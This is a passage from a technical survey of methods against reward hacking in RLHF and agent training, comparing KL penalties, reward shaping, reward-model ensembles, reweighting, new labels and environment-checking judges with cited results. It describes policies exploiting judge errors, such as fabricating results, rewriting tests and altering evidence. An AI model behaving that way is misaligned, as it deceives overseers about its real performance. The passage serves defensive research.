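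The coefficient is hard to choose. Three of the studies in this section used defaults of 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.05, a 500-fold range. The right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the coefficient. Copying a value from another project is therefore risky, and a developer has to try several and measure the true success of each. Once one works, the developer can use the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues to estimate how far to lower it after collecting more comparisons.

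*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that training programs clip their estimate of the policy's divergence from the reference model. Once the estimate reaches the limit, moving further from the reference model adds nothing to the penalty.

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can defeat any KL penalty. Apart from these, the main weakness of a KL penalty is that it does little to stop an exploit the reference policy already uses often, since using it every time adds little divergence. A penalty strong enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful learning.

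### Stopping early

Early stopping requires a measure of true success during the run, such as scores from a second judge on held-out tasks. The exact stopping point matters little if the curve of true success is as flat near its peak as it was in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured score tends to overstate its performance, an effect known as the winner's curse. Fu and colleagues evaluated ten checkpoints per method on 256 test prompts. At that sample size, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about three points. If all ten checkpoints were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest score would on average be nearly five points too high. A developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks before reporting its success rate.

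Stopping early also can't provide the improvement that a better reward model would have allowed. It keeps the best policy the run produced, including any bad behaviour that policy had already learned.

### Flattening high rewards

Very high scores are the most likely to contain large errors, so a developer can make them count for less. Fu and colleagues do this by comparing the policy's answer with one from the warmed-up model and passing the difference through a sigmoid:

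$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model would prefer the policy's answer to the warmed-up model's. A tie gets 0.5, a lead of 2 points gets 0.88, a lead of 4 gets 0.98 and a lead of 8 gets 0.9997. The first two points of improvement add 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 points to 8 adds less than 0.02. Training therefore still strongly rewards improvement over the starting point but gives little extra reward for extreme scores. One comparison answer per prompt worked well, so the method needs little extra computation.

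The team trained the Gemma model separately with each of several rewards, making one pass over about 33,000 prompts each time. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's answers with the warmed-up model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, with a correction for length.

| Reward during training | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (warmed-up model) | 50.0 | 899 |
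| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Score from five reward models merged into one | 60.7 | 1,073 |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the warmed-up model | 70.8 | 1,207 |

Clipping around the mean failed completely, probably because the mean was a running average, so the limits rose with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling on the score did help in a separate test.

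The table compares the models at the end of training, when the one trained on raw scores had collapsed, so it overstates the benefit for anyone who stops early. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little for the best checkpoint of each run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which makes it less important exactly when training stops. In tests on four base models, the sigmoid prevented collapse in three, and the fourth, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse with raw scores either.

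They also suggest stopping training when the shaped reward levels off, because the win rate was still high at that point in their runs. This would avoid repeated evaluations, but it isn't always safe. The reward from a pass-or-fail judge also levels off when the policy has learned to produce a bad output that the judge always accepts.

The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the agents discussed so far. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's lack of a *critic*, a network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that becomes unstable when they are large. Another possible reason is that dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes the flattening. For example, if a group contains two attempts with leads of 4 and 8, their shaped rewards are 0.982 and 0.9997, but after the division their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as without the sigmoid. A developer who wants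 high scores to matter less under GRPO may therefore want to leave out that division.

A pass-or-fail score already has a maximum, so reshaping it adds nothing. For graded scores, a developer can limit the learned score's influence with a more reliable check instead of reshaping it, such as the unit tests in SWE-RM's combined reward.

### Combining several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce the effect of one model's accidental error, because the others may not share it. If one of three models gives the invented boots a score of 5 and the other two give them 0, the average is 1.67. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the probability of inventing boots by about 5 before rescaling, compared with 148 under the faulty model alone. Averaging doesn't help if all three models make the same error and give the boots a 5, because the average is still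 5.

More generally, if $K$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If the errors of different reward models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of four models reduces the error variance by 37.5%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by 49.5%. No number of models can remove more than half. Penalising outputs on which the models disagree doesn't help with the remaining error, because an error shared by all the models produces no disagreement.

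*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in the gold-model set-up. In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues showed that ensembles do not remove errors their members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews this work and notes that ensembles help most when their members already differ before reward-model training, as models with different pretraining do.

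*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect some benefit from averaging reward models. It proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on the starting model's outputs, the gain from training on the proxy carries over to the true reward. Averaging brings the proxy closer to the true reward only to the extent that the individual models' errors cancel.

Newer experiments have had mixed results. The five merged reward models in Fu and colleagues' comparison shared a base model and training data and differed only in random seed and learning rate. Even so, averaging their weights turned a collapse into a win rate of 60.7%. (Merging weights is also cheap, because only one model has to score each answer.)

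*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used more varied judges, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and averaged the log-probabilities they gave to a solution being right. The reward became smoother, but with long training it kept rising while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the average easier to exploit. Still, the experiment shows that using judges from different model families is not enough on its own to prevent over-optimisation.

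An agent developer with two pass-or-fail judges could reward an attempt only if both accept it. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. If their errors are independent, together they accept 81% of successes and 4% of failures. If they make the same errors, the second judge changes nothing. The real benefit lies between these two cases, and the developer can measure it beforehand on labelled attempts. A second judge at the same price would at most double the cost of judging.

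### Reweighting old comparisons

Keeping the reward model accurate on the policy's current behaviour addresses the cause of over-optimisation more directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this without new labels.

One measure is based on an argument that the usual reward model goes wrong because it is trained only on outputs from the warmed-up policy. A reward model usually can't represent people's judgements exactly, so training finds the best approximation for those outputs. After the first update, the policy produces a different mix of outputs, for which a different approximation would be best. Even unlimited labels from the warmed-up policy would not lead to that approximation, so the estimate is what statisticians call *inconsistent*, and its error affects the policy's updates.

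For example, suppose the true quality of a shopping attempt is 2 if the agent compares two shops, 4 if it compares four and 2 if it compares six, but the reward model can only fit a straight line that predicts quality from the number of shops. The warmed-up agent compares two shops in 49% of attempts, four in 49% and six in 2%. Among 10,000 random pairs of its attempts, about 4,800 pair a two-shop attempt with a four-shop one, and only about 200 pair a four-shop attempt with a six-shop one. The best line therefore slopes upwards, and reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards comparing more shops. If the agent then compares two shops in 2% of attempts, four in 49% and six in 49%, the best line for its new attempts slopes downwards.

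Ackermann and colleagues correct the fit with *importance weighting*. They multiply each comparison's loss by how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to produce that pair than the warmed-up policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In the example, each comparison of four shops with six gets a weight of 24.5, and each comparison of two shops with four gets 0.041. The 196 comparisons of four with six now have the total weight that the 4,802 comparisons of two with four had before, and vice versa. This reweighting turns the line downwards without any new labels.

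The example also shows the method's weakness, because the whole correction depends on 196 labels. The paper's upper bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the warmed-up agent had never compared six shops, there would be no such cases to reweight.

The team alternated between refitting the reward model and training the policy on 100,000 samples. After each refit, they made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because the reward model should then be most accurate near that policy. They labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, and used the same model to measure how often the final policy's answers beat the reference answers in each dataset.

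| Task | Policy | Usual method (%) | With correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gain is large on summaries and much smaller on chat. The gain on summaries also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model (57.0% to 70.4%). Tuning the strength of an ordinary KL penalty improved the usual method but did not match these results.

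The contribution of the reweighting is less certain. In an ablation with the 1-billion-parameter model, the usual method won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The full method's additional 4.2 points are based on single runs, and results in the main experiment varied by two to three points between seeds.

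The weights in the language-model experiments also stayed close to 1. Raw weights would have been too erratic, so the team raised them to the power of 0.001 and limited them further. A weight of 24.5 becomes 1.003, and even a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of $e^{100}$ keeps a weight of about 0.90. Some of the remaining gain may come from refitting the reward model, since the breakdown doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the weighting.

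Moving the reference model is therefore the first measure to try, since it needs no new reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also found reference resets useful, and results in both papers improved with more training between changes to the reference. Importance weighting is less promising for agents. A trajectory's probability is a product over thousands of tokens, so the raw weights would vary even more than they do for short answers.

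### Collecting new labels

New labels cost more but can cover behaviour missing from the old data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning. For 1,000 instructions in each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared answers from the latest policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million. Most results are averages over eight seeds.

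After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its start. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distances in every variant that restarted from the warmed-up model. The gap between proxy and gold reward kept shrinking but never closed, and most of the improvement came by the third round.

The best reward model was trained on the labels from all rounds together. Using only the latest round's labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. This is partly because four rounds give more data, 4,000 comparisons in total. The diminishing returns also fit the law of Aouad and colleagues, under which the attainable gain grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by 4.9%, the third thousand by 2.6% and the fourth by 1.8%.

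Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear gain over using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging and taking the lowest score both improved substantially and performed almost as well as pooling the labels.

The weights each round started from mattered as much as the labels. Restarting from the warmed-up model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. They think its outputs had become too uniform for it to learn anything else. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

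Ackermann and colleagues successfully continued training from the latest policy. Their KL coefficient was 500 times as large, so their policies had probably not collapsed before each new stage began. Continuing therefore saves computation only if the developer catches over-optimisation early. The warmed-up checkpoint is worth keeping in case continuing fails.

For an agent, the labels can come from people or from a stronger judge, as they did for the small judge that Yang and colleagues trained on attempts from throughout their run. A new label corrects only errors that the labeller notices. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle into shared blind spots.

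This risk is greater when the new labels come from the reward model itself. Huang and colleagues update part of their reward model at every step, using the policy's internal activations as an extra input. For each prompt, they treat the answer with the highest score as better than the one with the lowest and train on that pair. The method takes little compute and raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But if the reward model gives an apologetic answer the highest score by mistake, the update reinforces the mistake.

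### Keeping the demonstrations in training

Reinforcement learning can make a policy abandon behaviour it learned from the demonstrations. Adding the supervised loss to the objective discourages this. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) shows that such a loss also protects against errors in the reward model.

They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible reward model. An imaginary adversary chooses the reward model, which has to fit the comparisons reasonably well but should give the policy as small an advantage as possible over a set of baseline answers, such as demonstrations:

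$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The comparisons don't determine the score of an unfamiliar kind of answer, so the adversary can set that score low if the policy relies on such answers. The policy therefore gains little from answers that look good only because no data contradicts them.

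The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the adversary can choose first without changing the result. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is the familiar reweighted one, $\pi^*$, and the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is $\beta \ln Z$. Since $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$, subtracting the average score of the demonstrations leaves

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\big[\ln \pi^*(y) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

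The reference term doesn't depend on the policy, and the rest is the supervised loss multiplied by $\beta$. Guarding against the adversary therefore amounts to continuing to imitate the demonstrations.

In a small example from the paper, there are three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data is one comparison in which the first beat the second. DPO minimises its loss by never giving the second answer, which still allows the model to give the third answer half the time. Adding a supervised loss on the winning answer makes the model give only the first.

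The boots example shows how adding a supervised loss differs from strengthening the KL penalty. Doubling $\beta$ from 1 to 2 cut invented boots from 50% of answers to 9%, but the agent also gave up much more often. If the developer instead keeps $\beta = 1$ and adds a supervised loss with weight 1 on demonstrations that find suitable boots, the optimum becomes 64% suitable boots, 25% invented boots and 12% giving up. The KL penalty keeps the agent close to all of the warmed-up model's behaviour, including its failures, while the supervised loss favours the demonstrated successes.

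The evidence for agents is indirect. Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires comparisons that cover good answers well. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter chat models, adding the loss to DPO gave better results than DPO alone, but they did not train online against a separate reward model. When Bansal and colleagues mixed imitation into reinforcement learning for mathematics, pass@1 was lower than with reinforcement learning alone.

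The supervised loss also pulls an agent back towards its demonstrator, which is a disadvantage once the agent outperforms the demonstrator, as Yang and colleagues' web agent did. A developer could reduce the weight on this loss during training, or replace old demonstrations with attempts by the agent that people have checked.

### Judges that check the environment

Unlike the measures so far, *Agentic Reward Modeling* gives the judge more evidence, by making it an agent that can inspect the computer after the attempt has ended. A screenshot may show a confirmation message when the file was never saved, and averaging or reweighting cannot reveal that.

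The judge first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out its plans and reasoning. If it can't decide from these, it looks up earlier screenshots. As a last resort, it runs commands or operates the computer. After a request to buy a book, for example, it can open the order page and look for the book. Judging an attempt is often easier than completing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but its verdicts on its own attempts agreed with the benchmark's test scripts 83.1% of the time.

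The scripts reject some real successes, so the researchers also had people label the attempts. All the judges in the next table used the same language model.

| Agreement with people (%) | Attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads only the transcript | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| ProRe, an earlier judge that probes the environment | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| *Agentic Reward Modeling* | 92.9 | 93.4 |

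For the weaker agent, the published precision and recall imply that the share of failures accepted fell from about 11% to 5%, but reinforcement learning can still find the remaining errors.

The better judge produced a better agent. After GRPO on 6,000 synthetic tasks with this judge's rewards, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on 34.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, up from 22.4% before training. With rewards from ProRe instead, it reached 30.5%. The benchmark's own scripts scored these tasks, so the agent could not have improved its score merely by exploiting the judge's errors.

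The judge adds considerable computation, averaging 17.4 steps per attempt compared with the agent's 28.5. The method also seems to need a strong model. In *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the same method with a 4-billion-parameter model gave verdicts that matched those of the test scripts on only 65.3% of OSWorld attempts.

*VeriCUA* addresses both problems by training the judge to decide what to check and when to stop. A separate, fixed model carries out the checks. When the task was to add notes to every slide, GPT-5.4 as the judge requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge requested one slide without notes, which was enough to establish failure.

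The judge was first trained to imitate a larger model's successful checks, then trained with reinforcement learning. It got the highest reward for a correct verdict without probing, and a wrong verdict without probing was penalised more than a wrong verdict after probing. Each finished attempt could be used for only one training check, because checking can change the computer's state and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the original state.

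| Agreement with test scripts (%) | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 81.4 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 68.7 |
| 4B judge before training | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| 4B judge after training | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The trained judge also used about half as many tokens for its checks as GPT-5.4 did. It had trained only on desktop tasks, so the gain on phones shows that some of its skill transfers. On websites, training added just over one point, and more than a third of the verdicts were still wrong, which makes them a poor basis for training a shopping agent.

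Training the judge also has a less certain benefit for the agent than for the judge itself. Wang and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter agent with rewards from either the trained or the untrained judge, and counted the tasks it solved at least once in four attempts. The agent solved 132 of 280 tasks with the trained judge and 128 with the untrained one, compared with 123 before the agent was trained with either. The four-task difference between the judges could easily be due to chance.

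Checking the environment works only if the evidence is there and the agent hasn't altered it. A judge that runs a test suite can be wrong if the agent has rewritten the tests, so the judge should use its own copy. In a live shop, the judge needs access to the agent's account but should not be able to place or cancel orders. *Agentic Reward Modeling* found that a judge with read-only access could still check most tasks.

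### Matching measures to failures

These measures can work together, but each one only addresses some failures.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Drift into outputs that the reward model scores badly | Exploits that the warmed-up model already uses often |
| Early stopping | Training past the peak of true success | Bad habits learned before the peak |
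| Capped or reshaped scores | Extreme scores that dominate the updates | Wrong ordering of ordinary scores |
| Several reward models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that all the models share |
| Moved KL reference | A penalty that holds a good policy too close to an old one | Errors in the reward model |
| Reweighted comparisons | A reward model fitted to outdated behaviour | Behaviour missing from the old data |
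| New labels | New behaviour without labelled examples | Errors that the labeller also makes |
| Added supervised loss | Loss of demonstrated behaviour | The demonstrator's own limits |
| Judge that checks the environment | Evidence missing from the transcript | Evidence that is out of reach or that the agent has altered |
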